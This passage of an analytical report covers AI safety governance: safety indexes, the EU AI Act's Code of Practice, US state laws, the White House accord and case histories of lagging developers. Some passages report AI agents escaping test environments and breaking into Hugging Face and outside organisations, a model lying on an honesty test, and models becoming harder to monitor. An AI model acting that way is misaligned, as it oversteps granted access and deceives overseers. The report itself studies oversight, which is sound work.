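Companies that disclose little are also hard to score. When the panel considered whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported. If graders treat missing information as neutral, a company with something to hide benefits from withholding it. An index could prevent this by stating in advance what score a missing answer receives.

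Critics also point to the graders' priorities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, though a company could oppose such a ban and still test its models carefully.

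The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they used. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether one reviewer was unusually harsh. By a rough calculation from the published letter grades, leaving out existential safety, the most contested area, would not change the order of the companies, except perhaps for Z.ai and Alibaba, which are only 0.01 points apart.

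The graders may also have ties to the companies. Kevin Klyman worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index before taking a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this. They say they had finished the 2025 scores by then and that another author reviewed his work. Few people have the expertise to grade these companies, and the companies want to hire many of them, so this will probably happen again.

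Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalises developers of open-weight models, because their business customers decide what safety controls to add. The complaint is partly valid for monitoring, but Mistral could still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and it has published neither. Meta released a safety framework while it was still offering its main models for download.

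The standards may also fit Chinese companies poorly. Graders mostly look for policies that a company has written and published voluntarily, but Chinese companies work under national laws, local rules and technical standards. Their absence from a Western list can be misleading, because a separate set of Chinese safety commitments mirrors the Seoul ones. An early edition of METR's index linked to a Carnegie article about them.

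To address this, the Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each area and includes a Chinese expert, Yi Zeng, on the panel. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for the rules they operate under. Both companies got higher grades than Meta for current harms, so the panel didn't simply mark down every Chinese company. But the institute lets each reviewer decide how much the rules count. It also recommends that Chinese developers stop relying on government guidance, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". A Chinese company might reply that responsible companies follow their government's guidance.

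### Whether any score has changed a company

There is good evidence that a score has led companies to publish more. For the first Transparency Index in 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to send reports instead, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The researchers received this information directly, so they didn't have to infer new disclosure from a change in the average score. It is still unclear whether the prospect of a better score mattered or a direct request would have been enough.

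The evidence is much weaker for safety practices. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He pointed out that more than half of the companies now answer it, after showing little interest at first. He has an obvious stake in the index's success, and internal discussions may change nothing. xAI, whose score fell the most, has also stopped answering the survey.

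Companies may copy each other without anyone ranking them. Anthropic claims that its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. Anthropic is judging its own influence, but the order of events fits its claim, and all three companies adopted their policies before anyone had graded such policies. A good example from a competitor may have influenced these companies more than later rankings did.

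A ranking can also influence companies through the people who use it. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index that scores telecommunication and technology companies on users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She found that the index gave campaigners clear, newsworthy, usable information. This is plausibly a first step towards changing a company, but campaigners must then put pressure on the company.

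Meta rose from sixth place in the winter 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index to fourth in July 2026, after publishing a fuller safety framework. The cause is hard to identify, because managers' embarrassment over the ranking and approaching legal deadlines in the European Union and the United States could each have prompted the new framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks in this period, and the institute mentions the deadlines when it describes the new frameworks.

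Researchers could test the effect of scoring without dividing a handful of companies into groups. Stelling and colleagues wrote a suggested improvement for each of their 780 combinations of company and criterion. They could send every company a random half of its suggestions, keep the other half private for a year, and then see which gaps each company had closed. A new law or a change of management would affect both halves about equally. Companies could still add the right sentences to their frameworks without changing what they do, so the researchers would also need evidence from staff or auditors that the new practices existed.

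## Voluntary codes with and without a law behind them

Outside graders can read only what a company publishes or agrees to tell them. A regulator with legal powers can demand the rest, and the European Union has had such a regulator for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. In the same year, governments in New Delhi, Washington and Paris collected promises with no legal backing, often from the same companies. Comparing these promises with the EU's arrangement gives some idea of how much difference the law makes.

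### How the EU Code works

The AI Act sets duties in general terms. Every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radioactive or nuclear materials, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But the Act doesn't tell a developer which tests to run for loss of control, or who should be able to stop a release.

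According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the EU Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is only for the few with the most advanced ones. One of the Code's commitments covers who in the company is responsible for severe risks. According to the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must define and assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

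The EU Code is a strict version of comply or explain. Under Britain's code for company boards, a firm can depart from a provision by giving its shareholders a reason. Under the EU Code, expense would not be a good enough reason, because the Act is binding. The developer also gives its explanation to the Commission's AI Office, not to the public.

Suppose a developer hasn't signed the Code and has one safety committee that both manages risks and checks its own work. Its gap analysis would list the Code's four responsibilities and show that the committee's assurance isn't independent. The developer could then argue that an outside auditor does the same job. The AI Office might accept this or ask to see the auditor's contract and reports. A signatory that assigns the four responsibilities to separate roles would have less to explain.

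Signing brings other benefits. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. It also said it would treat a company that hadn't implemented everything straight away as acting in good faith. A developer can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefits for that chapter. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, but the Act still applies to it. It must therefore still explain itself to the AI Office, whereas a developer that backs out of the Seoul commitments doesn't have to explain itself to anyone.

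### What developers hand over

The transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, in which a developer records how it built and distributes the model and how much computing power and energy it used for training. The form marks which answers are for the AI Office, for national authorities, or for companies that build on the model. It is a reporting template like the OECD's, except that its main reader, the AI Office, can ask follow-up questions and impose a fine for a misleading answer.

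Developers of the most advanced models also write a safety framework. Before releasing such a model, they write a model report that sets out the risks they assessed, their test results and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must report serious incidents too, within two days if critical infrastructure is badly disrupted and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the Code, they need to publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office therefore holds most of the evidence that a signatory has kept its commitments.

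The Code leaves many details open, and the signatories discuss these in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, where the AI Office explained how information on a model's real-world use could supplement tests before release.

The same meeting dealt with clauses that let a developer release a riskier model because a competitor has already released a comparable one. According to the German site Digital Magazin, the AI Office said that companies may rely on such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. But the AI Office hasn't yet settled how a developer would prove that a competitor's model is as risky as the developer claims. These clauses raise a problem close to the one in the race model, where a developer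 cuts safety because a rival is near. The pledges without a law behind them have no regulator to limit that excuse.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code. The best known are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other 13 are Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, WRITER, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

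The list has shrunk. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 companies on the first day. The big companies it named are all still there, so the missing companies are smaller ones. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed firms that don't develop general-purpose models.

No Chinese company is on the list. Of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments, eight have signed the whole Code and xAI has signed part of it. Of those eight, only Mistral had published no safety framework by the end of 2025. The Code has therefore done little better than its voluntary predecessors at recruiting laggards. However, the Act also applies to developers that never sign if they offer their models in the EU.

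### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's note, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests by then.

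The AI Office sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, testing by outside experts, and how the companies monitor their models after release. It sent the other set, which included its first questions about copyright, to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in its informal talks. This is similar to how the FATF puts pressure on countries that fall behind.

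Accounts differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Mondaq says more than 30 received the copyright set alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Polish journalists that about ten companies got the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* also gives a combined total of more than 30, so that figure probably covers both sets.

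Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included companies from China. None of them has signed the Code, but a developer that fails to answer the safety questions, or gives misleading information, can still be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model itself, demand changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. The AI Office also sent guidance on how outside testing should work, which helps a developer that is willing to comply but doesn't know how.

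The AI Office's hardest cases so far concern accidents at AI laboratories. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations without permission. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

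On 6 November the Commission asked both companies for more information. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

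The Act may not cover these accidents. Lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing, and both companies' models were being tested when they broke into other systems. If a court agreed, the AI Office could question a developer about how it protects the models it sells but not about how it contains the ones it is still developing.

Enforcement will also be slow. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission has drafted procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. This would protect the Commission from companies that stall, but it also shows how long a case might take.

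By early December 2026 the AI Office had asked many questions, but no fine had been reported. Virkkunen said that information requests always come first and formal investigations could follow. An open letter from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others argued that questions aren't enough, because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about test results and computing power. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office has taken a step in that direction by asking experts about embedded evaluations, in which outside testers work inside a company.

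### American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has developers write their own detailed rules and lets the state punish them for breaking those rules. In the EU, by contrast, independent experts wrote the detailed code, and developers may choose another way to comply.

SB 53 specifies which developers must have a safety framework and which subjects it must cover. This requirement applies to large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces the risk, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against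 staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk.

The law doesn't fix the thresholds or how good the safeguards must be. A developer could set a threshold so high that no model reaches it, and the state would have little basis for objecting. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This makes backing out more visible than under the Seoul commitments, but the developer can still weaken its policy as long as it discloses the change.

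New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same model with some tighter terms. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them and publish yearly reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. Illinois's SB 315 differs by requiring large developers to undergo audits. An auditor can compare a company's framework with what the company does, which addresses the main gap in the other two laws. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the result will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

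These laws cover a large developer whether or not it has signed anything, so Meta and xAI can't avoid them by staying off a list, as they have with the OECD's. But the penalties are small. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation, which is about half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $600 million. If a safety practice costs $15 million a year, more than a 2.5 percent chance of the maximum EU fine would outweigh that cost, but a single California fine wouldn't, even if it were certain. The state laws must therefore rely mostly on publicity, repeated violations and other people's use of the documents, for instance in court.

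Politics could also weaken state laws on AI. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has already tried to override them. A developer that expects another attempt to succeed has less reason to spend money on compliance.

### Pledges with no law behind them

The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 cover usage statistics and testing in more languages and cultures. The companies choose which statistics to publish and which languages to test, and nobody can penalise them if they do neither.

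The request for usage statistics required little that the leading developers weren't already doing. OpenAI and Anthropic had each published large studies in 2025 of how people use their models. Partnership on AI later found significant progress among the leaders in this area, but the summit did not prompt work that companies had begun before it. The request for more languages probably requires more new work, because good tests in Tamil or Swahili need native speakers and new questions. No one appears to have tracked which signatories have fulfilled either request.

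The White House accord of September 2026 deals with more dangerous matters in fewer than 400 words. Six companies signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Hindustan Times describes its four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
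- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both.

The accord leaves almost everything else to the companies, including which dangerous results should stop a release. CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* quotes a French lawyer, Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish companies that fail to comply. But he also thought companies couldn't simply ignore such a text while demands for regulation were growing. Elon Musk described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework".

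*‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord to President Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. More than 30 people sat around the table with Trump, but only six signed. Amazon and Microsoft were among those that didn't.

The companies have since added deadlines, which make it possible to tell when a company is late. On 3 December they met officials and agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have a board committee meet by then. The companies will set these standards themselves, so an auditor who measures a developer against them can't tell whether they are high enough.

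Political pressure may have helped persuade the companies to agree to the dates. Trump opposes federal legislation, so the accord's suggestion that its steps might one day become law carried little threat in September. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The companies agreed a month later. They may have been planning to anyway, and Trump could still veto a law.

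On 10 November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed another pledge, President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, promising mechanisms for shutting down their models, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the pledge lacks enforcement.

### Uptake, content and delivery

| | EU Code | SB 53 and RAISE Act | New Delhi commitments | White House accord |
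|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has obligations | 21 signatories and xAI; the Act also covers non-signers | Every large frontier developer | Companies that signed | Six companies |
| Who decides the details | Independent experts wrote the Code; a developer may show another way | The developer, on subjects the law lists | The signatories | The signatories |
| Who can see the results | Mostly the AI Office | The public sees frameworks; the state receives incident reports | The public, if companies publish | The board committee; no duty to publish |
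| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for a repeat in New York | None | None |
| Delivery by early December 2026 | Replies under analysis | Frameworks published in California; New York's law not yet in effect | No known count | First deadlines still ahead |

The number of signatures is a poor measure of a voluntary code's success. The Commission has another voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, whose first list of signatories had over 180 organisations. That code is also backed by a law, but it concerns far more companies and requires less of them than the safety chapter does. The White House invited specific companies to sign, so its six signatures aren't comparable with the number for either code.

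Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but aren't on the Code's list, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code but not the accord. If companies simply preferred promises without penalties, Amazon and Microsoft would have signed the accord first. They may have had other reasons for declining it, such as disliking a text that a competitor had written.

The accord and the Code overlap a good deal. The Code's four risk responsibilities include a board-level overseer, people who monitor the risks and someone who provides assurance, which is close to the accord's four layers. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter before they went to the White House, so forming an internal team by the end of December should mostly mean identifying one they already have. If they need to create it, they haven't done what they promised the EU. The accord's commitments are newer for Meta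 and Nvidia, although state law already requires large developers to describe how they govern risk.

Whether companies keep their commitments is hardest to compare, because the law changes who can observe it. Anyone could check which companies had published the safety frameworks they promised at Seoul, whereas signatories of the EU Code report mainly to the AI Office, which probably knows much more than the public about their safety practices. But customers, researchers and journalists can't put pressure on companies that fall short if they don't know which ones they are.

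### Whether a code works only with a law behind it

The Seoul commitments can't show what a voluntary pledge achieves when no law is expected. Nine companies that had no safety framework in May 2024 went on to publish one, though the commitments included no penalty. But the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their promises in Seoul, and those that sold to Europe knew a law was coming.

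The first year of the AI Act is a better test of what a law does before anyone enforces it. From August 2025 the Act required a public summary of training data, and the AI Office was offering informal talks. A year later, about 20 companies, or more by some accounts, had neither published a summary nor joined the talks. The law alone had not been enough to bring these companies into the talks, though some of them may not have been late with their summaries, since models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

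Well-known developers did respond as enforcement approached. On about 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's powers began, OpenAI explained how its practices match the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). It had signed the Code a year earlier, so the deadline is a plausible reason for the timing. But explaining existing practices takes little effort, and this doesn't show that OpenAI changed any of them.

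The evidence suggests that companies will publish documents and agree to meetings without a law, especially if they expect one later. An enforced law also lets regulators question developers that never joined a code and follow up on poor answers. Nobody has yet shown that a voluntary code, with or without a law behind it, makes a developer give up something valuable, such as the release of a profitable model.

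### Whether legal risk keeps companies away or quiet

Meta refused to sign the EU Code but later accepted an accord without penalties, which gives some support to the idea that a company might refuse to sign a code because its signature could be used against it. But Meta is still subject to the Act, and non-signers can expect more questions, so fear of the law is an odd reason not to sign. A company that refuses may object to particular measures, or may hope to satisfy the Act with less than the Code requires. Twenty-one other companies, including most of the large American developers, decided that signing made their legal position safer.

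The argument about candour is stronger in theory. A developer that describes an accident in detail may help a regulator fine it or a victim sue it. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". SB 53 creates a similar problem for promises, because if a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to remove any commitment it might break.

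So far, companies' reporting to the European Commission has been mixed. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their accidents before the public heard of them. But the first documents were inadequate, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen's explanation was that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If that is the reason, rather than legal caution, better monitoring would produce fuller reports, but a promise of leniency wouldn't.

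Many companies gave the OECD vague answers or links even though it can't fine them. Fear of bad publicity may be enough to make a company cautious, and a regulator that keeps reports confidential reduces that fear, though it adds the fear of a fine. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a developer's model, according to Mätzler. These give it information that doesn't depend on the developer's candour. The New York Times similarly relied on company emails when it reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack.

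The accord's first deadlines will be a small test of both claims. Four of the six signatories have made similar promises under the EU Code, while Meta and Nvidia haven't. If all six name a credible auditor on time, a law will look less necessary for this kind of step. If only those four do, the AI Office's questions will be a likely explanation, but with so few companies, differences in management could explain it equally well.

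## Case histories of developers that lagged

The order of events in a company's history can help explain why it changed. These case histories list each developer's promises, deadlines and publications in date order, and note any summit, ranking, legal deadline, customer demand or accident that came just before a change.

A single case is weak evidence that an outside event led a developer to publish a safety framework, because some such event was always close by. Every month from February 2025 to August 2026 is within two months of at least one event, even counting only these: the AI summits of February 2025 and February 2026, the July editions of the AI Safety Index, the start of the EU's duties in August 2025, California's law in January 2026, and EU enforcement in August 2026. A company that published a framework on a random day would therefore seem to have responded to something.

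The timing of a change is better evidence of its cause if the company gave its reasons, if the change matches what only one of the events required, or if a similar company faced the same event and did nothing. Customers seem to be missing from these histories, though contract talks are private and might not show up.

| Date | Developer | What it did | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| By about February 2025 | Meta | Published a framework | Seoul deadline |
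| February 2025 | xAI | Published a draft framework | Seoul deadline |
| July 2025 | Meta | Refused the EU Code | The Commission had released the Code the week before |
| About 1 August 2025 | Mistral and xAI | Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI one chapter | EU duties began on 2 August |
| August 2025 | xAI | Published a fuller framework | EU duties had begun; an index edition came out in July |
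| By June 2026 | Meta | Published a fuller framework | California's law was in force; EU enforcement was due in August |
| By June 2026 | xAI | Left the index's survey unanswered | No obvious event |
| September 2026 | Meta and xAI | Signed the White House accord | Several AI companies had disclosed accidents |

### Meta

Meta published a framework by about the Seoul deadline, so it didn't lag at first. It became a laggard on 18 July 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that it wouldn't sign the EU Code. According to Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kaplan thought the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also expected it to slow the release of advanced models in Europe and hurt European companies that wanted to build on them.

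Google signed the Code despite similar worries. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at its parent company Alphabet, wrote in a blog post quoted by Euronews that the Act and the Code risked slowing AI in Europe. Kaplan's objections therefore can't fully explain Meta's refusal. Meta may have given them more weight, or seen less benefit in the Commission's goodwill.

By June 2026 Meta had published a framework with more detail on how it identifies risks and how its models might cause harm. The Future of Life Institute also credits Meta with rewarding outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's index, but this overstates Meta's improvement because xAI's fall from fourth to seventh would alone have lifted Meta by one place.

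Legal deadlines explain Meta's fuller framework better than its poor ranking does. Anthropic, which already ranked first, also updated its framework as the American and European deadlines approached. Those deadlines applied to Meta whether or not it had signed the Code.

Meta has also accepted some outside scrutiny. It was one of four companies, with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that worked with METR to study what AI models could get away with inside the companies that build them, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that each company shared its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and approved which private information METR could disclose.

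Meta seems more willing to share information when it controls what becomes public. Similarly, the institute's reviewers considered its whistleblowing policy for staff reasonable as written but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

### xAI

xAI met the Seoul deadline of February 2025 only in form. Its first framework was a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A more complete version followed in August, six months late. Gallagher uses records kept by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes and breaches in companies' safety policies, and she argues for stricter rules.

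The August version appeared in the month the EU's duties began, soon after xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which calls for a framework. The July 2025 index is a weaker explanation for its release, because xAI did fairly well in it and was ahead of Meta. Euronews reported no reason from xAI for declining the transparency and copyright chapters.

The new framework contained a limit that outsiders could check, which is rare. xAI would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a standard test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI justified the release by saying the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control is arguably a greater danger with a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

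xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. This may mean that the limit worked and xAI improved the model until it passed. But a company can also train a model to do well on one known test without making it more honest elsewhere.

The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026, and no procedure connecting a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. The Grok Code case shows what can happen without such a procedure. That year, for the first time, xAI did not answer the institute's survey. If the ranking had embarrassed the company into improving, it would probably have tried to give the reviewers more evidence.

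### Mistral

Mistral has signed almost everything governments have asked it to sign, including the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the Paris Call. It also pledged to report to the OECD. In June it still had no public safety framework, and it finished last in the July 2026 index. By the end of November 2026 it had not filed its OECD report.

Mistral got an F in five of the index's six areas and a D− in the sixth, information sharing. Reviewers grading that area consider whether a company has signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so Mistral's signatures may have helped it there, but they couldn't make up for missing work in the other areas.

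Mistral is much smaller than Google or Meta, which could explain some of its results, since tests for dangerous capabilities need specialists and computing power. But size is a poor excuse for having no framework, because Cohere, another fairly small developer, and Magic, an American start-up, both published one by about the Seoul deadline. Cohere's came last when SaferAI's researchers graded the documents, so a small company may well produce a thin framework, but even that would give Mistral's customers something to compare and criticise.

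Size also can't explain why large companies did badly. xAI can afford to train some of the world's most advanced models, and it too received an F overall.

Mistral gives a different reason. It argued in a statement to Axios that a few companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone would itself be a risk, and that open models are a check on this concentration of power. Outsiders can examine a model they have downloaded, but they can't see how Mistral decided that the model was safe to release, and nobody can recall the model if that decision was wrong.

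The institute's reviewers also wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them. If they are right, Mistral probably lags more because it is unwilling to catch up than because it is unable to. It may also have given the EU's AI Office an unpublished framework, in which case publishing a summary could be enough to fix the problem.

### Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek

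Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. That December, Chinese companies made their own commitments, which mirror the Seoul ones. DeepSeek was among them, judging by the title of the Carnegie article in METR's index.

This changes how DeepSeek should be classified. It never joined the Seoul commitments, but it made similar promises in China. Those promises may not have included publishing a framework, so only Z.ai, which promised one in Seoul, has clearly broken a commitment by not publishing one.

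None of the three had published a framework by June 2026, but they differed in other ways:

- Z.ai had built some safety research into its products and had some means of responding to incidents.
- Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about how its models can act against their developers' intentions. The team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team share the safety work.
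- The institute listed no signs of progress for DeepSeek. It released its V4 model after the institute had chosen the companies for the 2026 edition.

The dispute over Chinese regulation directly affects these grades. The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D− for safety frameworks, even though neither has one, and gave DeepSeek an F. The institute explains that all three ratings largely reflect the rules the companies operate under. But the three companies are under the same national laws, so the reviewers must have seen some difference in what the companies did.

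Graders credit American companies for frameworks that California now requires, so it would be more consistent to credit any company for a practice that a law requires, if there is evidence that it follows the law. One argument against giving such credit is that obeying the law shows no initiative, but that would apply equally to the American companies. The law must also cover the risk being graded. For instance, a rule on labelling AI-generated images would be no evidence that a company tests whether its models can help make weapons.

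Without public documents, outsiders can't easily find such evidence. The three companies may do more than their grades suggest, but a foreign customer has no good way to tell. No clear event explains the few changes the companies have made. The institute has graded Z.ai and DeepSeek since at least July 2025, and neither responded by publishing a framework.

### Leaders that withdrew a promise to pause

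The companies at the top of the index have moved away from one of their strongest commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to pause development if a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped that promise.

Gallagher reports that two people at Anthropic gave different reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them would trigger a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

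These reasons call for different remedies. If the problem is pressure on the company's own testers, an outside evaluator could judge the model's capabilities. If the problem is competition, an honest test would make a unilateral pause more likely and so raise its expected cost, and only similar limits on close rivals would help. Kaplan's reason fits the race model, but competition is also a convenient reason for a company to give because it shifts the blame to others.

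In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had already argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power wouldn't tolerate commitments that reduced their returns.

Before the withdrawal, Anthropic also changed how it used its policy. It had endorsed SB 53, California's law on safety frameworks, but it didn't submit its main policy to comply. Instead, just before the law took effect, it published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The state can therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking the framework but not the main policy. This is the clearest case so far of a legal penalty making a company more cautious about what it promises.

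The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled promises to pause on their own, and that some of the companies had made those promises depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But they would act only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None has promised to go first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it, or who would decide, so a company could sincerely endorse a pause and never have to carry one out.

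Companies can also weaken a commitment without changing its text. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as "High" for cyber capability. Critics said OpenAI's own policy required models with that rating to have safeguards against acting contrary to their instructions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It admitted that it had no robust way to test for that ability.

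The same month, Google released a much more capable version of its Deep Think mode without publishing new risk tests. A spokesperson said the earlier tests applied because it ran on an older model, then added that Google had done further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, though this isn't proven. In both cases, nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

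### Embedded evaluators

Competition can also push companies towards stronger commitments. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

Others backed the idea. A week later, more than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which cites posts by the two companies' leaders and by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control, to do no other significant business with the company, and to be open about their access. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months.

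OpenAI also published its own terms. Its seven principles included time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

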